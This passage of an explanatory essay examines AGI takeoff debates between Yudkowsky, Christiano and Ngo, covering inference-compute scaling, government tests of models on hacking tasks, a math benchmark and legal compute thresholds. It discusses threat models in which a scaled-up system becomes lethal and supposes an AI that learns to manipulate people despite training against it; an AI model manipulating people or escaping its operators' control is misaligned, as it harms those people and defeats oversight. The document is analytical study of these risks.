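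A long chain of reasoning doesn't guarantee a correct answer, because the model can repeat the same steps or build on an undetected error. This kind of training also works best in subjects where software can check the answers. But language models can now use much more compute on a hard problem than on an easy one, which GPT-3 did only when its users arranged it.

Yudkowsky's reply to Ngo has therefore held up well. Developers found a way for their systems to use more compute at runtime before anybody had clearly built AGI. Yudkowsky was less right about what would have to change. The new models still predicted one token after another, as GPT-3 had, and differed mainly in how developers trained them.

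### A hundred attempts at one problem

The simplest way to use more inference compute is to try again. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that it fails a hundred times in a row is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. So the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

After 500 attempts, the chance of at least one correct answer is over 99 percent. A model that rarely succeeds on a single try can thus be nearly certain to produce the right answer over many tries, with no further training.

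But a person or program still has to find that answer among the 500. This is easy if answers can be checked reliably, as when the task is to open a combination lock or write a program that passes a reliable set of tests. Without such a check, picking one of the 500 answers at random is no better than asking once. Taking the most common answer may make the result worse. If the model gives the right answer 1 percent of the time and one particular wrong answer 20 percent of the time, more attempts make that wrong answer more likely to be chosen.

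An imperfect check limits how much extra attempts can help. Suppose one attempt in a hundred is correct, and a test passes every correct answer along with one in twenty of the wrong ones. Only about 17 percent of the answers that pass will be correct, even if the operator runs a million attempts. At that point, a better test would help far more than additional processors.

The calculation also assumes that the model has a 1 percent chance of solving the particular problem. A model that scores 1 percent on an exam may instead solve the same 1 percent of questions every time and never solve the others, in which case more attempts would not help. If its chance on a question is one in a million, a thousand attempts raise that only to about one in a thousand. The reader who replied to Yudkowsky made a similar point about GPT-3, saying that on some tasks, running a billion-parameter version hundreds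 or thousands of times could not match running the full model once or a few times.

### Why a system that anyone can turn up might be dangerous

Yudkowsky feared that developers would build an AGI that was tolerably safe at a low setting long before they could make it safe at a high one. During that time, everybody with a copy would have to refrain from turning it up. He expected DeepMind to build one first, a second organisation to follow within a year, and Facebook's AI laboratory, hobbyists and intelligence agencies that steal from one another to have it two years after that. He thought that even if the first three groups kept the setting low, the fourth would raise it to a lethal level.

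Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI, restated this argument in *Attempted Gears Analysis of AGI Intervention Discussion* after checking it with Rob Bensinger of MIRI. Bensinger made it somewhat less bleak by stressing that good security could gain a meaningful amount of time. He estimated that a responsible group that hurried where it could would take 50 percent longer than one that cut every corner, or two years longer, whichever was less. By comparison, allocating more processors to a finished system might take a few days.

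Tests at the low setting might not help much. Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI trained to believe that 2 + 2 = 5 in certain situations. He predicted that a much more capable version would work out the correct sum from the rules of arithmetic, because its general reasoning would be stronger than the exception. He thought training an AI not to manipulate people would fail in the same way. The AI would find new methods that nobody had trained it to avoid, and at the higher setting its operators might not get a second chance.

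The danger depends on the kind of scaling. A thief with a finished model's parameters can immediately give the model more inference compute or run more copies. Training a larger version requires data, skilled staff and probably months of work. Either way, the thief needs hardware. A group with a tenth of the developer's processors can't give the system more inference compute than the developer has already tried, unless it uses all its processors on a single task. A hobbyist with a stolen copy is therefore less dangerous, at least at first, than a government or the developer itself.

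If anyone could raise a system's capability in days by adding processors, that would also weaken Christiano's argument that somebody will already have put a slightly worse system to use. There might be no time to do so before the system went from useful to overwhelming. But the same system running on less compute would still be a very close precursor to the dangerous one. A cautious developer could run it with one, ten and a hundred units of compute and see how quickly it improves.

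A further difficulty for Yudkowsky is that anybody who can afford a hundred times as much compute this year might have used it on last year's model. If that model also improved with more compute, it could have reached the same level a little earlier, at a higher price. Scaling with compute separates the dangerous system from its precursors only if the precursors would have stopped improving as compute was added, or improved much more slowly.

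### How steeply, and how far

Almost every AI system improves at least a little with more compute. Chess programs improved this way for decades before AlphaZero, and GPT-3 did better when users gave it several attempts. Systems differ in how much they gain from each increase and in where the gains stop. The ability to scale well can therefore emerge gradually, with no one system being the first to have it.

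Go programs already scaled with compute before AlphaGo. They searched through possible moves and played better when they had more time to search, but their progress had stalled well short of the human champions. AlphaGo succeeded mainly by making better use of whatever compute it had. It kept the search and added neural networks that chose better moves to explore. Christiano noted that only about one of the four or five stones AlphaGo had gained over the programs of 2012 came from using more compute during play.

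Yudkowsky sometimes treated scaling as a matter of degree. In a comment on 19 September 2021, he wrote that AI methods that scale well are likely to do interesting things before methods that scale only with great difficulty. This suggests a weaker version of the marker, in which the first dangerous system need only scale much better than earlier systems.

Such a system could be easy to overlook. Suppose an established model scores 50 on a test and gains 5 points each time its compute grows tenfold, while a new one scores only 30 but gains 20. With ten times the original compute, the old model still leads 55 to 50. With a hundred times, the new one leads 70 to 60, and with a thousand times, 90 to 65. A company that compared them only at the original amount of compute would choose the old model and might never learn what the new one could do. Yudkowsky had told Christiano that the decisive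 technology might begin in much this way.

The example requires a large change in slope from one system to the next. If the slope had risen gradually, from 5 points to 7 and then to 10, there would have been a series of precursors, each dangerous at a somewhat lower price than the last. One of them would still be the first to become dangerous at a price somebody could pay. But calling that one "the first thing that scaled with compute" would only restate that it was the first dangerous system, without explaining why the systems before it were safe.

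## How far present systems improve with added compute

The idea that language models improve predictably with training compute dates from 2020, when Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained models of many sizes and compared their prediction errors. Their measure of error, called loss, is low when a model gives a high probability to the token that actually comes next. When they increased model size and data in the best proportion, the loss varied with training compute C as

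C^(−0.05)

Ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. A model with a loss of 2 typically gives the right token a probability of about 14 percent. With ten times the compute, its loss falls to 1.78 and the probability rises to about 17 percent.

That is a small return on a tenfold increase in compute, but developers kept paying for such increases. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year over the past decade. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months. The report describes scaling laws as highly predictive over a limited range, though simple ones sometimes break down. The laws also predict loss, and nobody has a formula for working out what a model can do from a loss of 1.78.

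Researchers have since looked for similar curves in reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that taught models to reason at length. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) describes experiments that took more than 400,000 hours of processor time. Each method's success rate followed an S-shaped curve, rising quickly in the middle and then levelling off at a ceiling. Some changes to the training method raised that ceiling, while others only brought the model there sooner. The researchers could also predict the result of a 100,000-hour run from its early part, so this kind of training is fairly predictable too.

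### Giving the same model a larger budget

Experiments with inference compute come closer to what Yudkowsky seems to have had in mind. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, ran such experiments on hacking tasks with the security company Irregular. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, each attempt could use up to 50 million tokens. Evaluators typically allowed between a tenth and a fiftieth of the tokens that recent models could use. When the record of an attempt grew too long for the model to read at once, the model replaced the older part with a summary and continued.

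Models solved about 8 percent of the tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so each further gain of the same size took twice as many additional tokens as the last. Runs at the 50-million-token limit still cost only about $10 on average, and the most expensive cost less than $60. Models released before November 2025 gained less from the larger budgets than those released that month.

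AISI's *More compute, more capability* later expressed the effect as an 80 percent time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes four times out of five, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' horizon on hacking tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14. Twenty times the compute allowed tasks about seven times as long. This sounds like a much larger gain than a few more percentage points per doubling, but both figures describe the same kind of experiment. The 14-hour figure is partly an extrapolation, because the longest task in the suite took 12 hours when AISI described the suite earlier in the year.

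Models can't complete some long tasks on a small token budget. AISI built a simulated network called The Last Ones, where an attacker has to complete 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. None of the models tested could finish it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) extended the work beyond hacking. It tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on up to 100 tasks from each of five benchmarks. Budgets ranged from 5 million to 30 million tokens, and a model could submit up to 999 answers to each task. Half the time, the model was told whether each answer was right, and otherwise only that the answer had been saved.

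Going from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on software tasks by about 25 percent. On a set of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within the usual budget. AISI's explanation is that extra compute helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code.

How the models used their tokens also mattered. Dividing a token budget among several short attempts worked best on questions that a model could answer from scratch each time, and worst on tasks that required building on earlier steps in a file system or program.

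### Eleven times the money on 68 unsolved problems

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, ran a much harder test in September 2026. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) gave five models 68 unsolved problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős's collection. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about these problems, chose ones that would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person solved them. A model had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

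Each model made one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model that Epoch tested before its release, solved two of the 68 problems. Two earlier OpenAI models and two of Anthropic's Claude models solved none.

Epoch then gave Astra more attempts, many with larger budgets. Counting every attempt, it solved five problems.

| Problem | Attempts that solved it | Cost of each solution |
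|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that all the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. They solved two and a half times as many problems as the benchmark run at about eleven times the cost. The comparison is rough because Epoch also changed the agent's setup between attempts and tried some problems more often than others.

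A pricing mistake produced a cleaner comparison. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch charged the benchmark run at an older model's rates, and the failed attempts actually cost between $545 and $572. During that run Astra also disproved problem 1 for $405, but Adamczewski and Bloom left this result out of the score because it was over the limit. Almost doubling the budget with the same setup therefore raised the total from two problems to three. The comparison is still imperfect because Astra was pacing its spending by the wrong prices.

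Astra failed to solve the other 63 problems. It tried 56 of them between two and five times each, and all 172 attempts failed. If each attempt had had even a 2 percent chance of success, all 172 would have failed only about 3 percent of the time. So for most of the list, a few more attempts at this price would probably have achieved nothing.

By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) counted 17 of the 68 problems as solved by anyone, many of them in an OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. Nobody had to produce those solutions on a fixed budget, so they don't show how much of the progress came from a better model and how much from more compute. But they suggest that Astra had reached its own limits rather than those of mathematics.

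### Whether anyone can afford to continue

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks that developers are running out of affordable ways to turn compute into ability. His *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025) compares two graphs that OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model. Using 100 times as much compute for inference raised o1's score on a high-school mathematics competition from about 20 to 80 percent, while using 100 times as much for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. At that rate, reinforcement learning would need 10,000 times as much compute to match the gain from inference.

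Developers could afford such increases at first because they were spending almost nothing on reinforcement learning. If it adds 1 percent to the cost of the original training, a tenfold increase raises that to 10 percent. Once the two stages cost the same, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the total from 2 units to 11. Ord estimated that reinforcement learning had already grown about a millionfold while at most doubling the cost of training. Another millionfold increase would multiply the whole cost by a million. He expected reinforcement learning to bring another jump or two in reasoning ability. A month earlier, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, he had allowed for only one.

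The remaining way to add compute is at inference, where it has to be paid for with every answer. Ord attributed most of the early gains from reasoning models to chains of thought about 30 times as long, which make each answer about 30 times as expensive. He also argued that more inference gives a model more time to solve a problem without making it more intelligent.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) accepts that the gains from reinforcement learning come largely from longer outputs, but disputes how long those outputs stay expensive. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27 percent on a difficult mathematics test. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Each token cost more, but the total cost still fell to about a third in eight months. Epoch very roughly estimated that the price of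 a given level of ability falls 5- to 10-fold each year. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) also found a rapid fall.

Epoch had doubts about the 10,000-fold figure too. Ord had read it from a few points on graphs whose scales OpenAI had mostly left unlabelled, and training methods had probably improved since. In one study, which used far less compute, a newer method gained more than twice as much as an older one from each tenfold increase in compute. But Epoch conceded that its own price trend might overstate the abilities of small models, which tend to do better on benchmarks than in other uses.

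The two sides are largely describing different costs. Ord is concerned with the cost of the best available performance, which can keep rising while last year's best gets cheaper. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, adds that higher spending may only reflect larger tasks. Redwood estimated that frontier models do tasks near the limit of their ability for roughly 3 percent of what a person would cost, and reported that this share had not risen as the models improved.

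Whether a company can sell expensive answers at a profit matters less for Yudkowsky's argument, because somebody who wants one very dangerous result has to pay for it only once. If that result costs $10 million today, Epoch's trend would bring the price down to between $100,000 and $400,000 in two years. The ability would then spread to more and more people, as Yudkowsky feared. But a few rich organisations would probably have it first, and the rest of the world would see some of what it could do, which is closer to Christiano's picture.

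### Which system passed the marker

If scaling with compute means improving with more training, GPT-3 and the smaller models before it already showed this marker when Yudkowsky proposed it. Some of the trends OpenAI reported in 2020 continued smoothly over more than seven orders of magnitude.

If the test is whether a general-purpose model can make good use of more time on a hard problem, the best candidate is o1, which OpenAI released in preview in September 2024. It was a real change, but related measurements do not show a sharp break. Ord plotted a similar step at Anthropic, from Claude Sonnet 3.6 to the reasoning model that succeeded it, Sonnet 3.7. Sonnet 3.6's score was only slightly below the line through Sonnet 3.7's results. Reinforcement learning had raised performance a little at the same answer length, then allowed the model to continue along that line for about 30 times as many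 tokens. AISI's results also show gradual change. Each generation tended to get more from a large budget, although newer models did worse than their predecessors on about 10 to 30 percent of tasks.

AISI had estimated that the time horizon of AI models on hacking tasks was doubling every 4.7 months. In 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed well above that trend, and AISI could not tell whether this was an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. The two models solved nearly all of the longest tasks on a fixed budget of 2.5 million tokens, so the improvement did not come just from giving them more compute at run time.

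Nobody has yet shown the kind of system Yudkowsky feared most, one that goes from tolerably safe to lethal when its owner adds processors. In experiments so far, success rates have risen gradually, and each further gain has taken more compute. But these experiments tested only fairly modest spending. In AISI's tests, the newest models were still improving at 50 million tokens, or about $10 a run, and a government could spend a million times that.

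In the September 2021 Q&A where he contrasted GPT-3 with MuZero, Yudkowsky said he could imagine scaling alone taking a system somewhat past human level, without the recursive self-improvement he had once thought necessary. He therefore found it more plausible that the world would "hang out at interesting not-superintelligent levels" for a while before any runaway improvement. He wasn't sure this would help, and he still expected an AGI well beyond people in every respect to find many ways to improve its own code.

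This concession makes his view harder to refute with smooth curves, because it allows for a long period of steady improvement before the dangerous part. But it also makes the marker much less useful. If AI systems stay a little above human level for a year or two, companies will build many of them and put them to work. The system that eventually runs away will then have many near-equal predecessors, unless something other than scaling sets it apart.

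### Training compute in the law

Legislators have also set compute thresholds. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, about 30 times what OpenAI used for GPT-3. The developer must then assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. The developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can apply the same duties to a model below the threshold. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP. California's law includes compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the total.

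The compute threshold is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for danger. Its main advantage is that developers can calculate a model's training compute before the model exists, whereas they can't test for dangerous abilities until there is a model to test. The threshold also exempts most small companies, since few can afford a training run of that size.

Inference compute weakens the link between a model's training compute and what it can do. The hacking models whose horizon rose from 2 hours to 14 had the same training compute at both inference budgets. Ord cites estimates that a thousand times as much inference compute can make up for a hundred times less training compute. On tasks where that trade-off holds, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, well below both thresholds, could match one trained with 10^26. Reinforcement learning can also weaken the link, because its first large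 gains in reasoning added little to total training compute.

Distillation opens another gap. A small model trained to imitate a large model's answers acquires much of the large model's ability without repeating its training. The European count includes the compute used to generate those answers, but that may be a tiny fraction of the compute used to train the large model. New York's legislature addressed this problem in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025, which also covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million to make. Epoch noted that distilled models seem more brittle, so some may be less capable than their test scores suggest.

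Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability every year, by a factor of three to six according to estimates cited by Genewein and colleagues. At a factor of three, a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today will need less than 10^25 in a little over two years, and at a factor of six, in about 15 months. The largest training runs are also growing, so a rising number of ordinary models exceed any fixed compute threshold, while efficient models with once-exceptional abilities fall below it.

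Lawmakers could change the training-compute threshold, but no single threshold can account for what users do with a model after training. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting a model's abilities over a range of inference budgets and comparing models at the same budget. AISI now tests models this way and is trying to find the smallest budget beyond which more compute doesn't help a model complete harder tasks. Without this information, a regulator can't tell whether a model failed a task because it lacked the ability or because it ran out of tokens.

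## The idea of a core of general intelligence

The core of generality marker concerns how a system thinks rather than how much compute it has. Yudkowsky believes that a fairly compact set of mental mechanisms, which develops because it helps with a few tasks, can also make a mind competent at many others. He thinks the AI systems of 2021 lacked such a core and covered many subjects by combining an enormous number of shallower patterns.

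Yudkowsky stated the idea most directly in June 2022, in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect disaster. It refers to a "relatively simple core structure" that explains why complicated minds work, and why general intelligence exists at all instead of many unrelated special-purpose abilities. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* describes general intelligence as whatever lets human brains do astrophysics, although evolution never selected for skill at it.

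Nobody has said exactly what the machinery is. Yudkowsky's hints suggest that it involves searching for an action whose predicted result scores well by some standard, as people do when they make plans. To make a scenario concrete, he once described a human mind as a chimpanzee's abilities plus some reflection. Those abilities were senses that can be directed in imagination, a library of concepts, memories of events and practised skills. He also told Ngo that he was reluctant to speculate in print about clever ways to reach AGI. His caution makes sense if he is right, but it means that other people are arguing about a mechanism he has only partly described.

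### Deep and shallow patterns

Yudkowsky calls a way of solving problems deep if it works on problems that look different on the surface. In a September 2021 discussion with Ngo, he gave the example of a system that learns to drive red cars. It will also be able to drive blue ones, whether its makers want that or not, because the two tasks have almost everything in common. He thought that proving theorems, doing science and manipulating people also have far more in common than they seem to. A mathematician who proves a small theorem to help prove a larger one is pursuing a goal through smaller goals, as a politician does.

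A shallow pattern works only close to the examples it came from. Yudkowsky would have liked to say that a system built from such patterns might learn to predict 27 × 18 but not the area of a rectangle 27 metres by 18 metres. He admitted that Codex had shown these two problems to be closer together than his example implied.

He thought GPT-3 and MuZero had a "weirdly shallow kind of generality". Neither was as smart or as deeply general as a chimpanzee, but MuZero was better than one at a wide variety of video games, and GPT-3 at a wide variety of text problems. He attributed this to gradient descent, the usual way of adjusting a model's parameters to reduce its errors. Gradient descent can memorise shallow patterns far faster than evolution can add genes.

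Yudkowsky thought a shallow system could perhaps prove the ABC Conjecture, a famous problem about the prime factors of two numbers and their sum. It would use self-play to memorise a huge number of proof patterns and would search very deeply, without thinking about mathematics as abstractly as people do. Astra's proofs of Erdős problems therefore don't count against his view, but they also don't show that Astra has a core.

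Ngo doubted that the deep patterns had to occur together. He imagined an AI scientist that reasons well about experiments lasting a few hours or days, but loses track of what it is doing after a week because nobody trained it to remember for longer. He thought systems could differ in how much ability they had to plan their effects on the world. Yudkowsky replied that the amount matters less than the machinery that any amount requires. He said that asking people in the 16th century for one mRNA vaccine is not much different from asking them for a hundred million.

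Yudkowsky also argued that people who don't know what two abilities have in common will overestimate how easily an AI could have one without the other. Ngo answered that people also make the opposite mistake, lumping abilities together when they don't know how each one works. Yudkowsky agreed. Someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears, for example, might assume that any creature that can see can also hear. So neither could settle the question by pointing to how little anyone knows about intelligence.

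The history of AI gives Ngo some support. People once thought logic, strategy games, language and art all needed general intelligence, but developers have built systems that can do much of each without anything Yudkowsky would call a core. Yudkowsky took a different lesson from GPT-3. He had argued to Hanson in 2008 that people have a visual cortex but no car-design cortex, so the brain must reuse general machinery to design cars. GPT-3 later generalised more widely than he had expected, with a simpler design. This is good evidence against Hanson, who expected AI to need separate training for each field. It is much weaker evidence for a core, because Yudkowsky himself thought GPT-3 had gained its breadth without one.

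### From chimpanzees to people

Humans and chimpanzees are the main reason to believe that a core exists. Yudkowsky's argument, which he made at length in the debate that Yudkowsky and Christiano held, goes roughly as follows:

1. Natural selection shaped human brains for tasks such as chipping flint handaxes, making water pouches and outwitting other humans.
2. People with much the same brains went on to build nuclear power stations and travel to the Moon.
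3. Natural selection works by adding genes, and it had time to add only a limited number after the human and chimpanzee lines separated.
4. Those genes can't have contained a separate solution for each new field, so they must have added something that works across many fields.
5. A small change to a chimpanzee-like mind can therefore make it vastly more general, and AI developers might come across a similar change.

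In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare human and chimpanzee brains. Both have the same main parts, and neither has a special module for engineering. Some of the wiring differs, and humans have a more developed prefrontal cortex, but the most obvious difference is that the human brain is three or four times larger, a size it reached gradually.

The weakest step is the claim that there were few genetic changes. Human and chimpanzee DNA differs at about 35 million single letters. Most of these differences probably do nothing, but nobody knows how many of the rest affect the brain. The argument could still hold if that number were fairly large. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes of information, and none of it can be about nuclear physics, which nobody had discovered when the genome evolved, so people must learn nuclear physics with abilities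 that evolved for something else.

The leap could also have been a lucky accident, perhaps one that needed fifty mutations to occur together. That would almost never happen, but only a species it had happened to could ask how it came about, so the existence of people doesn't prove that the change was likely. However, human brains grew over millions of years, which looks more like a long series of small improvements.

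Yudkowsky has another reason to expect that training will find the same core of general intelligence that evolution did. When a mind has false beliefs about the world, its predictions fail, and gradient descent corrects whatever produced those predictions. He thinks this pushes very different minds towards the same way of working out how the world behaves.

Even if every step is right, the argument shows only that a general mind of this kind is possible, not that developers will build one before something else with large economic effects. Yudkowsky granted that other kinds of AI might come first and "hang around for a few years", but he objected to treating this as the default when nobody had described what such an AI would be like.

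### A larger brain of the same kind

Neuroscientists have found little sign that the human brain has a special design, at least in its number of cells. Suzana Herculano-Houzel developed a way to count brain cells by dissolving the tissue into a uniform soup and counting the nuclei in a sample. She found that human brains have about 86 billion neurons, roughly three times the estimate for chimpanzees.

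She also compared how brain weight increases with the number of neurons in different groups of animals. Rodents with more neurons also have larger neurons, so a rodent with 86 billion would need a brain weighing more than 30 kilograms. In primates, brain weight rises roughly in proportion to the number of neurons. The human brain, at about 1.3 kilograms, is about as heavy as expected for a primate with that many neurons.

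If people simply have more of what monkeys have, then the core may be very old. Small primates would have had it long before it made much difference, and the human leap would be a result of scale. That would count against the idea that the core is a missing part that works as soon as somebody adds it. But a count of neurons doesn't show how they are connected, so it can't rule out an important change in wiring.

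Developers have already increased the size of language models by much more than evolution increased the size of the human brain. Yudkowsky and Soares report that GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion parameters and that an unofficial estimate for GPT-4, released four years later, was 1.8 trillion. That growth equals about five fourfold increases in a row. The models improved a great deal, and Yudkowsky remarked that many abilities seemed to appear together between GPT-2 and GPT-3. Yet none of these steps produced a gap in ability as large as the one between chimpanzees and people.

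So making a network four times larger is not enough in general. Anyone who still expects such a leap must think either that the networks lack something primates have or that they haven't yet reached the right size. Yudkowsky and Soares say that another three- or fourfold increase might be enough, or that it might take a new design and ten years of research.

### What evolution was selecting for

Christiano accepted that the human leap was abrupt, but he thought it had a simpler explanation. Chimpanzees are nearly useless for building a civilisation because evolution did not select them for it. It selected them for having surviving offspring, and they got better at that gradually. Abilities that evolution is not selecting for can change very suddenly. AI developers do select for usefulness, so he expected AI's usefulness to grow much more smoothly.

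Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, defended this argument with a made-up example about himself. Suppose he studies physics for years and then needs abstract algebra for his research. He will learn it much faster than most beginners because he already knows so much mathematics. A graph of his ability would show a sudden leap in algebra but not in physics. If he had set out to learn algebra from the start, neither subject would show a leap.

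Yudkowsky agreed that the growth of generality should look at least somewhat different when people are trying to produce it. But he called Christiano's reply an argument from ignorance. He said Christiano had shown that AI might not repeat the human leap, then gone back to assuming smooth progress without calculating what the curve should look like under the new conditions. In Yudkowsky's view, evolution never passed through a species with 10 percent of humanity's impact because the underlying mental machinery doesn't work that way, whatever evolution was selecting for.

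In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo divided Christiano's argument into two claims. He gave a 50 percent probability to the first, that human progress would have been much less abrupt if evolution had selected for culture all along. He gave 30 percent to the second, that developers will continually pursue whatever makes AI more capable. One reader pointed out that Christiano needs both claims, so Ngo should be about 85 percent confident that the argument fails. Ngo replied that he had moved only slightly towards expecting a fast takeoff. With each level of detail, he became less sure that he was still arguing about what mattered.

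To make the first claim more concrete, Ngo imagined breeding monkeys for thousands of generations, each time selecting those that seemed closest to building a technological civilisation. Shah expected the monkeys to progress much more smoothly than human ancestors had. Ngo leaned slightly towards thinking they would still make a sudden leap.

Ngo and Shah also disagreed about whether AI developers would make progress smoothly. Ngo thought that researchers might look in the wrong direction for years while computers got faster. When somebody had the right idea, far more computing power would be available than it needed, and AI would improve all at once. Shah replied that people plan ahead far better than evolution does. Even if they didn't, he said, progress would be smooth as long as they kept choosing the more useful systems.

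Christiano's explanation seems right about what developers are trying to do. Their efforts are less certain to make progress smooth, because an ability can be very valuable and still not work at all until several other things are in place. Ngo's thought experiment about monkeys is one way to explore this possibility, but nobody can run the actual experiment.

### Culture and language

Another explanation is that people learn from each other far better than chimpanzees do, and aren't individually so much cleverer. Nobody works out how to build a power station alone. Each generation inherits earlier discoveries and adds a few of its own. Ngo thought that chimpanzees had fairly good memories and social skills, but seriously lacked language, imitation and teaching.

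Experiments with children support this. In 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and two-year-old children. The children were about as good as the chimpanzees at problems involving space, quantity and cause, but much better at learning a solution by watching someone else. At that age, they had had little time to learn from their culture.

A small improvement in copying can also have a large effect. Suppose each person who knows a skill teaches it to one other, who learns it correctly with probability p. The expected number of people in the chain who have the skill is

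1 + p + p² + p³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − p)

If p is 90 percent, the skill lasts for 10 people on average. At 95 percent it lasts for 20, and at 99 percent for 100. Ngo cites simulations by Lewis and Laland in which culture likewise became much more useful as copying improved. A species whose learning improved steadily might therefore have very little culture for a long time and then rapidly accumulate a lot.

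One of Ngo's readers objected that some skills are much easier to copy than others, so the number of skills in a species' culture could still grow gradually. For example, a species might be able to pass on how to catch a fish long before it could pass on how to build a house. Ngo thought this was a good point, though he expected accurate copying to matter more when one skill depends on another.

He considered three reasons why no other species has a culture like ours. He gave 40 percent to the idea that culture is not much use until a species is close to human in other ways. He gave 45 percent to the idea that evolution missed an opportunity, perhaps because language needs both a speaker and a listener, and because speakers can lie. He gave the remaining 15 percent to the necessary skills being very complicated. The missed opportunity explanation fits Christiano's view best. If culture is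 useless until late, AI might also improve suddenly.

The cultural explanation doesn't completely replace the idea of a core. Psychologists have raised chimpanzees among people, and the most successful learned at most a few hundred signs. Exposure to human knowledge was not enough, so human brains must differ in some way that lets them use it. But the difference might be a talent for learning from others rather than a general ability to solve new problems.

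Whether culture explains most of the human leap matters for AI. A language model learns from a large part of what humanity has written before anybody uses it, so if culture is the main explanation, AI may already have had much of the benefit. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly warn that language and science may not be thresholds for AI, because AI systems had some knowledge of both from the start.

Ngo raised a related difference between brains and neural networks. Genes can't pass on what an animal's parents knew, so every animal has to learn about the world for itself. He and Yudkowsky agreed that this forced humans to become good at learning new things. Neural network training doesn't have this restriction. GPT-3's parameters take up about 350 gigabytes at the usual precision, more than 450 times as much as the human genome. Gradient descent can therefore store many particular solutions, whereas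 evolution had to produce a good learner. This is a reason to think AI could become useful in many fields without a core, and that developers might find the core later than evolution did.

### Whether general intelligence is all or nothing

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI alignment, went further than Yudkowsky had in the debate by arguing that a system either has general intelligence or doesn't. He compared this to universal computation. Given enough time and memory, a universal computer can carry out any calculation that any other computer can, while a simple pocket calculator can't, however fast it is.

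Ruthenis thinks people are universal in a similar sense. They can form a new concept out of simpler ones, then reason about it without thinking of its parts. For instance, they can treat a long series of chess moves as a strategy, or thousands of traders as a market. Because they can keep doing this, he believes they can in principle understand anything that mathematics can describe, limited only by memory and time.

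As evidence, he points out that people can work out why an animal behaves as it does, even when the animal is better at something than they are. If general intelligence did not exist, he would expect octopuses to carry out successful plans that no human could understand. This is not very strong evidence, because people who came across a process they could never understand might easily mistake it for chance.

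Ruthenis also proposes an explanation for how language models can do so much without being general. On this account, a model can solve an equation with an unfamiliar variable name because it has learned a template with a gap for the name. He suggests that larger templates cover whole types of equation, and still larger ones cover mathematical reasoning or literary criticism. The model can fill in its templates in countless ways, but it can only gain new ones through further training. He admits that a model with enough templates would be very hard to tell apart from a general intelligence by its behavior.

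A serious problem with the comparison to computers is that almost anything can be universal. Rule 110, for example, is a row of black and white squares in which each square's next colour depends only on its present colour and those of its two neighbours. With the right starting pattern and enough squares, it can carry out any calculation a supercomputer can. If general intelligence is like this, the threshold could be so low that neural networks crossed it in the 1990s and nobody noticed because it made so little difference.

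A universal computer can also be slow. ENIAC, an American computer completed in 1945, could in principle run a modern program with enough memory, but it could do only about 5,000 additions a second. Computers were already universal then, and they changed the world over the following decades as they became faster, cheaper and easier to program.

Ruthenis replied that having a universal part is not enough. The system must also use that part on its own concepts, and it needs a large stock of them before this works. Otherwise, he said, the AI researchers of the last century, who wrote rules for reasoning by hand, would have succeeded. This is a reasonable answer, but it makes the comparison much less attractive, because a precise mathematical line separates universal computers from other computers, whereas the number of concepts a system has and how well it uses them vary by degree.

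Another critic accepted that universality might be all or nothing but expected the abilities beneath it to grow continuously. Suppose solving a new problem means forming 20 new concepts, each of which depends on the one before. A system that gets each concept right 80 percent of the time will solve about 1 percent of such problems. At 90 percent it will solve 12 percent, at 95 percent it will solve 36 percent, and at 99 percent it will solve 82 percent. Anyone who looked only at whether problems were solved would see systems go quickly from failing almost all of them to solving most of them. But there would still be many systems in between, and developers could watch the underlying ability improve.

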